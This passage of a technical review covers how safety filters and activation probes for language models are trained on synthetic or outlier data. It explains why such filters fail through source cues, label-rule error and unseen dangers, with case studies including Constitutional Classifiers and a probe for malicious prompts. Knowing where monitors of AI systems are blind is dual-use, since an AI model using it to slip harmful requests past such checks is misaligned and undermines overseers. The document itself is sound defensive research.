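With the threshold set to catch 95% of anomalies, outlier exposure cut the false alarm rate from 34.9% to 9.5% for CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. For a text classifier trained on newsgroup posts, with Wikipedia sentences as outliers, it cut the rate from 42.4% to 4.9% when catching 90% of anomalies.

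Synthetic outliers did much worse than the web pictures. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, the false alarm rate was 32.3% without outliers, 37.3% with GAN-generated outliers and 11.8% with the web pictures. Variety mattered more than quantity, as increasing the kinds of outlier from 10 to 30 helped a good deal, but a further increase to 50 hardly helped.

In the rule above, μ is now the density of pictures on the web, so the detector flags whatever is more typical of the web than of CIFAR-10. A chatbot filter built the same way would flag text more typical of the web than of the chatbot's users. Much of that text is harmless, and the filter would miss a dangerous request written in the style of an ordinary user.

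Bitterwolf and colleagues derived what several such detectors estimate when they have unlimited data. Let b(x) be the probability that a training example at x is normal rather than an outlier. Detectors that put outliers in an extra class of their own can rank inputs by b(x), and so, in effect, do "energy-based" detectors, which use the size of the network's raw outputs. Outlier exposure ranks them by

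b(x) [c(x) − 1/K] + 1/K

where K is the number of normal classes and c(x) is the probability of the likeliest one, assuming x is normal. The score mixes two questions: whether the input is normal, and whether its class is clear. With two classes, an input that is certainly normal but equally likely to belong to either scores one half, exactly what a certain outlier scores.

In their experiments, the kind of outlier affected the results a great deal, while the choice of score made little difference on average. They trained the detectors on CIFAR-10, using OpenImages, another large photograph collection, as the outliers. The table shows the share of new outliers that each detector accepted as normal when its threshold was set to accept 95% of normal images.

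| Detector | Classrooms | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no outliers | 50.0% | 47.9% | 60.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 0% | 9.6% | 54.1% |
| Separate network that estimates only b(x) | 0% | 6.2% | 83.8% |

The separate network accepted more than half of the images in CIFAR-100, which shows different objects from CIFAR-10 in much the same style. It did worse on them than a classifier trained without outliers. It also accepted 66% of assorted pictures from Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR came from, so it had probably learned to recognise the collection more than the objects.

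Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure also lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of normal images, because it had trained the network to be unsure of anything unfamiliar.

### Outliers made to order

A builder without a suitable collection can place artificial outliers just outside the benign data. *VOS* (2022), short for virtual outlier synthesis, does this in feature space, where each input is represented by the numbers the network computes before choosing a class. The method estimates the distribution of each normal class, samples points from its low-likelihood edge and trains the network to treat them as unknown. Feature space is far more compact than pixel space, so the samples land near the boundary they are meant to shape. VOS reduced errors in detecting unfamiliar objects in a scene by up to 9.36% compared with the best earlier method,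 according to *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025).

This choice of μ defines danger as whatever lies slightly outside the familiar classes in a feature space the network learned for another purpose. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats, and a detector based on distance in feature space did barely better than chance. Virtual outliers at the edge of the cat class would not help detect a dog whose features fall in the middle of it.

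Language models can write outliers from a description. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 70B wrote the outliers, and a smaller model learned to sort text into two normal classes and one outlier class. The table again gives the share of outliers the detector lets through when it accepts 95% of normal text. The column for no outliers shows the best of four standard methods.

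| Normal text | Outliers | No outliers in training | Synthetic outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | School maths problems | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| News comments | Film reviews | 61.9% | 10.2% | 0.1% |
| Unethical but non-violent conversations | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 89.7% | 55.8% | 22.0% |
| Unethical but non-violent conversations | Discrimination and hate speech | 91.7% | 66.4% | 50.6% |

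The detector trained with synthetic outliers beat every method that used none, but it still passed more than half of the harmful conversations in the last two rows, which are closest to what a safety filter faces. Abbas and colleagues also named the test category in their prompts, such as film reviews or "drug abuse, weapons, banned substances", so these rows are weak evidence about dangers nobody has thought of. A detector trained on synthetic maths problems and statements about minorities did recognise programming problems, an unnamed category, perfectly, but programming problems look nothing like news comments.

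Training on example outliers helps less with unforeseen outliers that resemble normal data. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the "anything else" class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### Whether unseen dangers can be detected at all

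In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when any algorithm could succeed with benign data alone. They call the problem learnable if, as benign data accumulate, a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error for every combination of benign and dangerous distributions under consideration.

If the two classes may overlap and nothing else restricts them, the problem is not learnable from benign examples alone. Suppose benign and dangerous inputs are equally common, and benign inputs follow N(0,1). If dangerous inputs follow N(3,1), the best boundary is at 1.5, and if they follow N(−3,1), it is at −1.5. The training data contain only benign inputs, so they are the same in both cases, and the algorithm has to return the same classifier. That classifier could flag inputs beyond either boundary, but its error would then be 10.0% in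 both cases instead of 6.7%.

Fang and colleagues proved that even when benign and dangerous inputs don't overlap, classifiers of limited capacity, including ordinary neural networks, still fail in general, because dangerous inputs may lie in the gaps between benign ones. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disproved a conjecture by Fang's team by extending the result to classifiers of any capacity, even if the number of examples needed is allowed to vary from case to case.

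Both teams also found conditions under which detection works. Fang and colleagues consider the case where inputs are bounded and only finitely many benign distributions are possible. They show that the problem is then learnable exactly when, for each benign distribution, one classifier is nearly the best against every dangerous class that might accompany it. The pair N(3,1) and N(−3,1) does not meet this condition.

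Garov and Chaudhuri show that a minimum distance between the classes makes detection possible without dangerous examples. If every dangerous input is more than τ away from every possible benign one, the classifier can pass whatever lies within τ of a benign training example and flag the rest. It never misses a dangerous input, and its false alarms shrink as the examples fill in the benign region. Filling that region can take a very large number of examples. If benign inputs filled a cube with sides of 20τ, covering it would take at least 10^d examples with d features. The assumption is also doubtful for text, given how much one word can change. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because the benchmarks have convenient properties like this separation.

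Some reported failures come from the benchmarks too. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose "unseen" outliers included a class that the model had trained on. Removing that class from the test raised the chance of ranking an outlier as stranger than a normal input from 33% to 91%. But the paper also found a gap between detectors trained without outliers and classifiers trained with them, as Li and colleagues had. In Li's experiments, keeping only the feature directions most useful for a given set of outliers improved a standard detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others, and finding them required real examples of the outliers.

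## When only one class is synthetic, the classifier can learn the source

When the benign requests in a training set are real and the dangerous ones are synthetic, each request's label also matches its origin. Anything that reveals the origin, such as a stock phrase, unusually tidy punctuation or a typical length, is a source cue. Source cues predict the label in that training set, but they don't indicate whether a real request is dangerous.

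Suppose a filter uses two features of each request. The first, x, is a weak but true signal that follows N(0,1) for benign requests and N(1,1) for dangerous ones. With equal base rates and costs, the best boundary is at x = 0.5 and the lowest achievable error is 30.9%. The second feature, s, is 1 if the request contains a phrase that the generator overuses and 0 otherwise. All the synthetic dangerous examples contain the phrase, and no real request does. The classifier with the fewest training errors flags every request with s = 1 and ignores x. It scores perfectly on any test set built the same way, but in use no request contains the phrase, so the filter misses every dangerous one.

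A cue can do serious damage without being perfect. If a share c of the synthetic dangerous examples contains the phrase, whatever their value of x, then the training density of dangerous requests without it is (1 − c)p1(x). The classifier flags a request without the phrase when this exceeds p0(x), which happens when

x > 0.5 + ln[1/(1 − c)]

For these requests, the cue has the same effect as a base rate that is too low. With c = 90%, the classifier treats danger as ten times rarer than it is.

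| Synthetic dangerous examples with the phrase | Boundary for requests without it | Error on a synthetic test | Misses on real data | False alarms on real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 30.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 50% | 1.19 | 20.2% | 57.7% | 11.6% |
| 90% | 2.80 | 4.9% | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| 100% | None | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A stronger cue improves the filter's results on a synthetic test but makes it miss more real attacks. The cue causes fewer additional misses when the true signal is stronger. If dangerous requests follow N(3,1), a 90% cue raises the miss rate from 6.7% to 23%.

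The cue also causes false alarms if it appears in benign users' requests, perhaps because a language model helped write them. No benign training example contained the phrase, so the filter flags all of these users, however low their x. Real generators seem to leave many such cues, since a network could tell photographs from their generated counterparts almost every time.

### Simulated attacks in the DARPA data

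In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory compared intrusion detection systems, which watch a computer network for attacks, for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Lippmann, Fried and colleagues explain in *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems* that the laboratory could not record attacks on a working network, because that would have exposed private information and might have damaged the network's systems. The laboratory also considered removing private information from real traffic and inserting attacks into it, but rejected this partly because inserted attacks tend to leave artifacts.

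They therefore simulated everything on a private network. Software imitated hundreds of secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail and browsing the web. Some of the emails matched the word and word-pair frequencies of about 10,000 real messages, which is moment matching for text. The team launched more than 300 attacks of 38 kinds and took some care to keep them from standing out. For instance, when attacks used a particular graphics service, the simulated users used it too. At ten false alarms a day, the best systems caught 63% to 93% of the kinds of attack in the training data, but missed roughly half of the new ones. The 1999 round had more than 200 attacks of 58 types, according to Lippmann, Haines and colleagues in *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*.

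In 2000, McHugh objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* that nobody had shown the data to be suitable. The laboratory said its background traffic resembled that of Air Force bases, but the only supporting statistics it had published were the word frequencies in emails. McHugh warned that the data might give developers unrealistic expectations about detections, false alarms or both. He mainly raised questions and left most of them for others to answer.

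Mahoney and Chan (2003) report in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* that one of their own detectors caught many attacks because of time to live (TTL), a packet counter that routers lower so that lost packets eventually expire. The TTL was one lower in attack packets than in background traffic. They believe it differed because the laboratory had generated attacks and background on different machines, even when the packets carried the same sender's address. Both classes were synthetic, but generating them by different processes still created a source cue.

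To test how well a detector could perform using such cues, Mahoney and Chan built one that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It read one byte from the first packet of each incoming connection. During training on attack-free traffic, it recorded which of the 256 possible values occurred. Afterwards it raised an alarm, at most once a minute, for any value it had not recorded. The best version read the third byte of the sender's address and caught 79 of 177 attacks, or 45%, with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the 1999 evaluation had caught between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect, with up to 100 false alarms allowed.

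They then mixed in about the same number of hours of real traffic from a university web server in both the training and test periods, shifting the timestamps so that it appeared to belong to the simulated network.

| Byte examined | Attacks caught in simulated traffic | False alarms | Attacks caught in mixed traffic | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's address, first byte | 64 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
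| Sender's address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Sender's address, fourth byte | 71 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| TTL | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
| Window size (data the sender can accept), high byte | 15 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| Connection options, fourth byte | 15 | 2 | 0 | 255 |

The detector had done well because the simulated background was too uniform. Only 29 outside addresses opened connections in the attack-free weeks of the simulation, compared with 24,924 in the real traffic. TTL took 9 values in the simulation and 177 in the real traffic, while window size took 7 values in the simulation and 523 in the real traffic. All 50,650 simulated packets that opened a connection had identical connection options. The real traffic also contained misspelled keywords, damaged packets and meaningless values in unused fields, none of which appeared in the simulation.

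An attack on a public web server therefore stood out because it came from an unfamiliar address, but most new visitors to a real server also come from unfamiliar addresses. With real traffic in the training data, presumably every value of the third address byte had already occurred, so the detector never raised an alarm. The sender's address still revealed only one kind of attack, a flood of packets with forged addresses. That detection made sense because the forged addresses came from an unassigned range.

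More serious detectors had relied on the same cues. Mahoney and Chan sorted the detections of five systems, four of them their own, by whether each had a plausible explanation. With 100 false alarms allowed, one system, LERAD, detected 87 attacks in simulated traffic, 49 of them for plausible reasons. In mixed traffic it detected 30, of which 25 were plausible. The plausible share rose for all five systems, but the number of plausible detections fell, partly because real traffic produces more false alarms and so reaches the limit sooner. Mahoney and Chan call their criteria somewhat subjective, and their real traffic came from only one server and contained some suspicious requests.

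Mixing also works only for fields in which the real traffic varies. The university's traffic all went to a single server, so mixing it in could not reveal whether the simulation's destination addresses were a cue. The simulated data stayed popular despite these findings. *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) still described it as widely used and as having known artifacts.

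### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Filters for language models have a similar problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested probes that detect malicious prompts. These prompts include requests for harmful content, jailbreaks that try to talk a model out of its safety rules, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Fomin combined 18 public datasets for a total of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious.

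Cross-validation, the usual test, divides the prompts into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so the training and test sets both contain prompts from every dataset. In this test, a probe on the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996, meaning it scored a random malicious prompt higher than a random benign one 99.6% of the time. Fomin then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains on all the datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912, so the probe misranked about 9% of such pairs instead of 0.4%. For three other language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

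Part of this drop may come from the calculation, which pools scores from many separately trained probes whose scales may differ. But accuracy on individual datasets fell too. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of the ordinary company emails in the Enron dataset when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it included none. On six datasets with an official test split, accuracy fell by between 1.2 and 25.4 points.

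The datasets' origins differ in more than whether the data is synthetic. The datasets include emails, chatbot instructions, attempts to extract a password and the output of software tools. After Fomin merged two datasets with the same set-up, six contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so for these eleven the origin determined the label.

However, there was also a gap on five datasets that contain both classes, averaging 12.5 points. A prompt's label cannot be determined just from knowing that it came from a mixed dataset, so the perfect cue in the two-feature example cannot fully explain the gap. A probe may also learn patterns that separate the classes only within one dataset, such as the way one team phrased its attacks. Leaving out a dataset can also remove the only examples of a certain kind of attack, in which case missing coverage causes some of the gap.

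A classifier trained to name the dataset a prompt came from provides direct evidence that source cues were available. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. It used the output of a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. With the raw activations, it was right 89.1% of the time.

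To find out whether the malicious-prompt probe relied on such cues, Fomin computed a retention score for each of these features:

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j

Here w_j is the weight of feature j when the probe trains on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight without dataset i. A score near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. Fomin counted features with a score of 0.5 or lower as dataset-dependent, which included 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features in Llama-3.1-8B and 44% in Gemma-3-27B. For Llama, the share ranges from 14% at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. One feature that was much more active on malicious prompts than on benign ones kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out.

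These results do not prove that the dataset-dependent features caused the gap, and Fomin does not say they did. Removing all 14 from the Llama probe changed the average AUC on mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for the loss.

Fomin also tried seven standard repairs, six on Llama and the last on Gemma. None came close to closing the gap.

| Repair | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets |
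|---|---|
| Adversarial domain training, which penalises activations that reveal the dataset | +0.4 points, but unstable between runs |
| Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 points |
| Giving small datasets more weight, by inverse size | −1.0 points |
| The same, by the inverse square root of size | −0.5 points |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 points |
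| Balancing the two classes | 0.0 to −0.1 points |
| Setting 22 dataset-dependent features to zero | +0.7 points |

For the second repair, removing 16 random directions instead of the ones that identify the dataset changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the dataset-identifying directions must also carry some information about danger. Removing them raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one set of email injections and lowered it by 34.4 points on a set of injections in tool output. Removing everything that reveals the source may therefore also remove part of the true signal. The tuning was not exhaustive, so better versions of these repairs may exist.

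Leave-one-dataset-out testing takes little compute for probes and is worth doing, but a builder needs dangerous examples from at least two generators, because holding out the only generator's examples would leave no dangerous class to train on. With two, the test shows whether what the filter learned from one generator carries over to the other. The test misses cues that both generators share, and Fomin likewise warns that it understates the gap when similar methods produced the datasets.

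### Generating both classes in matched pairs

The alternative is to stop the cue from predicting the label. In the two-feature example, suppose the same generator also writes the benign examples, and a share c of them contains the phrase, as in the dangerous class. The training ratio of dangerous to benign is then c p1(x) / [c p0(x)] for requests with the phrase and (1 − c)p1(x) / [(1 − c)p0(x)] for those without it. The factors cancel in both ratios, so the boundary returns to 0.5.

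Many builders would prefer to keep their real benign data and add synthetic benign examples to it, but this helps only a little. Suppose half of the benign examples are real and half synthetic, and 90% of the synthetic examples in each class contain the phrase. Among training requests without the phrase, benign ones then outnumber dangerous ones by 5.5 to 1. The boundary for these requests is at 2.20, and the filter misses 89% of real dangerous requests instead of 96%. If every synthetic example contains the phrase, the filter still misses all of them. As long as only the benign class contains real data, the absence of the cue is evidence that a request is benign.

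*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, describes a filter trained largely on data from a single pipeline that produces both classes. It builds on the method of Sharma and colleagues and divides its written rules into 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the developers specify a benign counterpart that keeps the topic and sensitive vocabulary but changes the intent. For instance, a request for help with arson might be paired with a question about how investigators recognise it. The benign version takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or detection.

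The pipeline retrieves a real prompt, then has the generator write both members of a pair in one step. Both imitate the real prompt's length, tone and vocabulary, so that neither style nor tidiness reveals the label. The pipeline also applies disguises such as role play and unusual encodings to both members. A pair, its variants and its translations always go in the same set, whether training, evaluation or test. Otherwise the filter could recognise the topic of a test prompt from its counterpart in the training set.

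The released dataset contains 1,259,451 records:

| Type of record | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless, but close to a harmful subcategory | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Ordinary harmless | 216,137 | 17.2% |

The developers compiled the release from a pool of at least 623,000 records. Only 231,231 of these, well under half, belonged to a pair, even though every harmful subcategory had a mirror.

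Pairing removes useful evidence. A word that occurs in 20% of real dangerous requests and 1% of benign ones is strong evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of 20. In perfectly matched pairs that ratio becomes 1, and the classifier learns to ignore the word. The ordinary harmless records restore some of this evidence because few of them should contain such words. But about 42% of the records on sensitive topics (the first two rows of the table) are harmful, which amounts to an assumption about the base rate within those topics. The real rate for a particular chatbot may be very different.

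The smaller of two filters, with 0.8 billion parameters, had a false alarm rate of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts, averaged over seven public benchmarks. Its average F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught, was 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best of the eight rival filters. The report gives inconsistent figures for the larger filter, which has 4 billion parameters. One table lists 4.7% false alarms and 7.7% misses, while another lists 3.5% and 9.6%.

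These figures call for caution, partly because they are the developer's own. The pipeline also took some of its real prompts from the training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and two versions of Aegis. Four of the seven benchmarks come from the same collections, so by Fomin's standard they are tests on familiar sources. The larger filter's biggest leads over its rivals were on two of these, ToxicChat (8.9 points of F1) and WildGuard (7.3 points). Some rivals probably had a similar advantage, including a filter from the makers of WildGuard.

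The developers also reviewed 1,420 of the errors and judged that the benchmark's label was wrong in 51.5% of them. Correcting those labels reduced the smaller filter's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. But the developers judged the labels by their own rules and reviewed only cases where the filter disagreed with the benchmark. The review would not have found harmful prompts that were labeled safe by both.

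The body of *HaloGuard 1.0* contains no ablation that isolates the effect of pairing. That would require training the same model on the same number of records, but with benign examples unrelated to the harmful ones. The results could equally come from the fine subcategories, the imitation of real style, the amount of data or the base model.

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a change in how the pipeline translated its prompts. An early version translated only the harmful ones, so the filter learned to associate non-Latin script with harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then translated both members of each pair into 46 languages, which reduced the problem but did not remove it. On a multilingual benchmark, the smaller filter's false alarm rate was 22.1% for English and 22.5% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean together,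 but 68.5% for Indic languages and 62.7% for Southeast Asian ones.

The report attributes the last two figures to thin coverage, noting that harmful records make up a smaller share of the data in those languages than in English. But a smaller harmful share should, by itself, make a classifier flag fewer records. Some other difference between the translated classes may still act as a cue. The report gives no comparable false alarm rate for the early version, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

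Builders can look for leftover cues before training, even without real dangerous examples. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, generate synthetic court communications to train a model that routes legal documents. They train a simple classifier on surface features alone, such as length, metadata and particular phrases. If it predicts a label better than chance, they rewrite the material. They also plant cues to check that the test can find them. Where a surface feature legitimately carries information, they allow it for that label and test whether metadata still predicts the label among examples that share the feature.

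This check covers only the features on the list, and a large network may learn others. A builder with real benign data can also train a network to tell real benign requests from synthetic ones. Both sets have the same label, so any success must come from differences in style or content that have nothing to do with danger. If the same generator wrote the dangerous examples, they probably differ from real requests in many of the same ways.

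## Text written by language models as training data for filters and probes

A filter trained on generated requests could put the boundary in the wrong place even if those requests were indistinguishable from real ones. A language model asked to write dangerous chemistry requests produces text that fits the concept of danger it learned in training. If that concept differs from the real one, the data has label-rule error, meaning that some labels are wrong and so is η.

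Let η_g(x) be the probability that x is dangerous according to the generator's rule. With unlimited data and a flexible classifier, the filter flags inputs where η_g(x) exceeds one half. The sign condition fails wherever η_g(x) and η(x) lie on opposite sides of one half. More data doesn't reduce this error, because it only brings the filter closer to the generator's rule. Matched pairs don't help either, because the same rule determines which member of a pair counts as harmful.

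When dangerous requests are rare, a small disagreement about what counts as dangerous causes a larger share of them to be missed. Suppose every request has a hazard score and is dangerous if the score exceeds a cutoff. The generator in effect uses a slightly different score, with a cutoff that marks the same share of requests as dangerous. Both scores follow N(0,1), and their correlation is r. If half of all requests are dangerous, the generator's rule misses a fraction arccos(r)/π of the dangerous ones. The last column of the table was calculated numerically.

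| Correlation between the two scores | Dangerous requests missed, base rate 50% | Dangerous requests missed, base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 15% |
| 0.95 | 10.1% | 33% |
| 0.90 | 14.4% | 46% |

Even with a correlation of 0.95, the filter misses a third of the dangerous requests when only 1% of requests are dangerous, and a third of its flags are false alarms. At that base rate, most of the dangerous requests lie just above the cutoff, where a small difference in score changes the answer. The same filter would make no errors on examples labelled by the generator's rule.

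A generator can also distort the dangerous class if its content filter blocks most of the requested examples. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe training a Polish safety classifier partly on prompts from an OpenAI model. When they requested prompts about self-harm, the service's content filter let through only 14 of 200, so they used templates that combined lists of verbs, targets, actions and contexts instead. Synthetic text made up 507 of the roughly 1,246 self-harm examples in the training set, so much of what the classifier learned about self-harm depends on what the team put in those lists.

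### Writing the rule down

Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's chemical-weapons filter, starts from written rules rather than a model's own notion of danger. Sharma and colleagues call these rules a constitution. They list as harmful the acquisition, production and use of chemicals restricted by an international treaty. The harmless list covers ordinary chemistry, such as medicines, cooking and school experiments, and ordinary topics outside chemistry. It also covers harmful topics outside chemistry, such as phishing and counterfeiting, because the filter is meant to catch only chemical-weapons requests.

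A "helpful-only" model, which has no safety training and so rarely refuses, writes queries for every topic on the lists, then writes both harmful and harmless answers to each query. Another model removes any refusals. To add variety, the pipeline translates and paraphrases the examples, changes the instructions that surround them and disguises them in various ways. The team also adds a fixed pool of harmless text collected from outside contractors, because they chose not to use customers' conversations. The contractors' text appears only in the harmless class, so a classifier could learn to treat signs of that source as evidence that text is harmless, although the class also contains generated text.

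The team fine-tuned one classifier on this data to classify users' inputs and another to classify the model's outputs. They chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms below fixed limits on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and on a benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Real benign data therefore affected the boundary even though most of the training data was synthetic.

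Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the same examples, and the version previously trained only to predict text made the best classifier. The safety-trained version did worse, probably because it still applied a standard of harm from its earlier training that differed from the written constitution. For instance, it might classify every discussion of explosives as harmful, while the constitution covers only those related to chemical weapons. The helpful-only version also did worse, which the team attribute to similar biases.

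Labels are hardest to get right near the boundary. For the chemical-weapons filter, the team left out one automated source of examples because its "benign" requests were too similar to the harmful categories and made the training data noisier. But examples near the boundary would also be the most useful for learning where the boundary lies. Dropping them makes the labels cleaner but moves the training set closer to the blatant stand-in, N(4,1).

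### False alarms on advanced chemistry

The filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The increase was larger in 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, where the model itself refused 3.6% of requests and the filter blocked a further 3.4%.

The filter's false-positive rate was much higher on harder exam questions. It wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad collection of multiple-choice questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level set. An average over all traffic can hide this difference. If one conversation in 200 resembled a GPQA chemistry question, those conversations would add only 0.13 percentage points to the overall refusal rate, even though the filter would refuse about a quarter of them.

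Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result mainly to limited capability, since a small classifier may lack the knowledge needed to judge advanced technical text. To support this, they trained classifiers of several sizes and found that, at a fixed level of robustness to attack, larger ones generally had fewer false alarms on the chemistry questions.

The training data may also contain too few hard benign cases. Most of the published harmless chemistry topics are everyday or school subjects, while the harmful topics are technical. Suppose that, among requests at the level of a GPQA question, the training set has 20 dangerous requests for every benign one, while real traffic has 1,000 benign requests for every dangerous one. Then η, the probability that such a request is dangerous, is about 95% in the training data and about 0.1% in use, even if every label is correct. A classifier that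 learns its training data perfectly would therefore flag the chemist's benign request.

The scaling result does not rule this out. A larger model has probably learned more chemistry before fine-tuning, so it may be less affected by a gap in the benign data. Adding harmless graduate-level chemistry to the training set while keeping the classifier's size fixed would separate the two explanations.

Two ablations, in which the team retrained the classifiers without part of the data, come close to this test. In the first, they removed all the generated harmless examples and kept the contractors' pool. Including the generated examples improved robustness by more than 40%. Without them, the filter probably gives harmless requests higher scores, so its threshold has to rise to keep false alarms down, and more attacks pass. In the second, they removed ordinary chemistry, ordinary topics outside chemistry,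 or harmful topics outside chemistry from the harmless list, one at a time. Each removal worsened performance, especially for the classifier that reads outputs, but no single part mattered most for both classifiers.

These results show that the choice of harmless examples strongly affects the boundary. But both ablations measured how many attacks the filter caught, not how it treated advanced chemistry. A preliminary experiment supports the data explanation more directly. The team found topics that one version refused too often, added them to the harmless list and retrained, and false alarms fell.

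An earlier prototype provides less clear evidence for the same conclusion. It covered more kinds of weapon and refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. With the same rules about harm, the improved method refused about 1.74%. The improvements included a much longer harmless list, but also new thresholds, more data and more augmentation, so the list's contribution is unknown.

### The 2026 successor

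In January 2026, lead authors Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei, with Sharma and other colleagues, described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its training data still comes from written rules, which now cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main changes are in the architecture. A linear probe scores every conversation using the activations of the guarded model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. If that score is high enough, a separate classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. This classifier evaluates answers together with their questions, whereas the earlier output classifier evaluated only the answers.

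From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the team ran the system in the background on real traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries. This rate is not directly comparable to the older 0.38% that the paper sets it against, because the older figure came from 5,000 conversations and a system whose thresholds allowed more false alarms. When the team rebuilt the older design and set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs without the probe refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed more computing power. Much of the fall from 0.38% probably came from the thresholds and other changes rather than the new architecture.

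An average over all traffic cannot show whether chemists now fare better. In one respect they may not, because the team found that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The team's suggestions for future work include training data that better represents production traffic and synthetic examples aimed at the intended boundary. These suggestions fit the explanation that missing hard benign cases caused at least part of the problem.

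### A probe for high-stakes conversations

The probe in the successor system was trained on much the same data as the larger classifiers, but other teams generate data specifically for probes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect conversations in which a model's answer could lead to significant harm, such as those about medical or investment decisions.

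When the team asked GPT-4o directly for examples, it relied too much on particular words, so they had it first write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then write prompts for each situation in varied tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of every prompt from 1 to 10. To get the final set of about 8,000 prompts, the team removed those rated from 4 to 7, those GPT-4o rated with low confidence, and those that a simple word-counting classifier could identify from a few telltale words.

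The team trained the probe on activations from Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on six other datasets, most of them written by people, including medical notes and conversations with a chatbot. The mean AUC was 0.916. With a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model that read the text directly. At that threshold, if one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, about 4% of the probe's flags would be correct. The team therefore recommend using the probe as a first filter, since it takes little compute, and passing the cases it flags to a more accurate classifier.

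GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and unclear cases were removed from both. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of "high-stakes" rather than a broader one. The tests could not detect this kind of label-rule error, because the test labels would contain it too. However, people who labelled a sample by hand agreed substantially with GPT-4o, sometimes more than with one another. GPT-4o's labels also correlated with some dangerous behaviours that others had identified independently.

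The models did differ somewhat in the rules they used to assign labels. On one dataset where the stakes were especially debatable, the probe did much better than most of the language models. Only Llama-3.3-70B, the model whose activations the probe takes as input, did about as well. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that what counts as high stakes may vary from one language model to another.

The word-counting filter did not remove every shortcut either. The probe flagged a harmless question about a food delivery because it mentioned an "emergency exit", and stopped flagging it when the team deleted "emergency". Words such as "minor" could lower the scores of serious conversations.

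Adding 32 labelled conversations from the same source as a test dataset improved the probe, and with more, it outperformed the best language model. The synthetic examples were still useful when 256 such conversations were available. So the probe learned much of the task from the synthetic data, and a small amount of data from the test dataset's source could partly close the remaining gap.

### How many generated examples a probe needs

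More generated data helps only up to a point, which Checkervarty measured for three kinds of probe. One detects high-stakes situations, another detects replies that could harm a person, and the third detects whether a reply follows the user's instructions. Checkervarty trained the probes on activations from Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google, using between 10 and 590 examples written by four language models, then tested them on 14 datasets totaling 6,462 conversations.

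To compare the probes, he fitted a curve to the AUC after n training examples:

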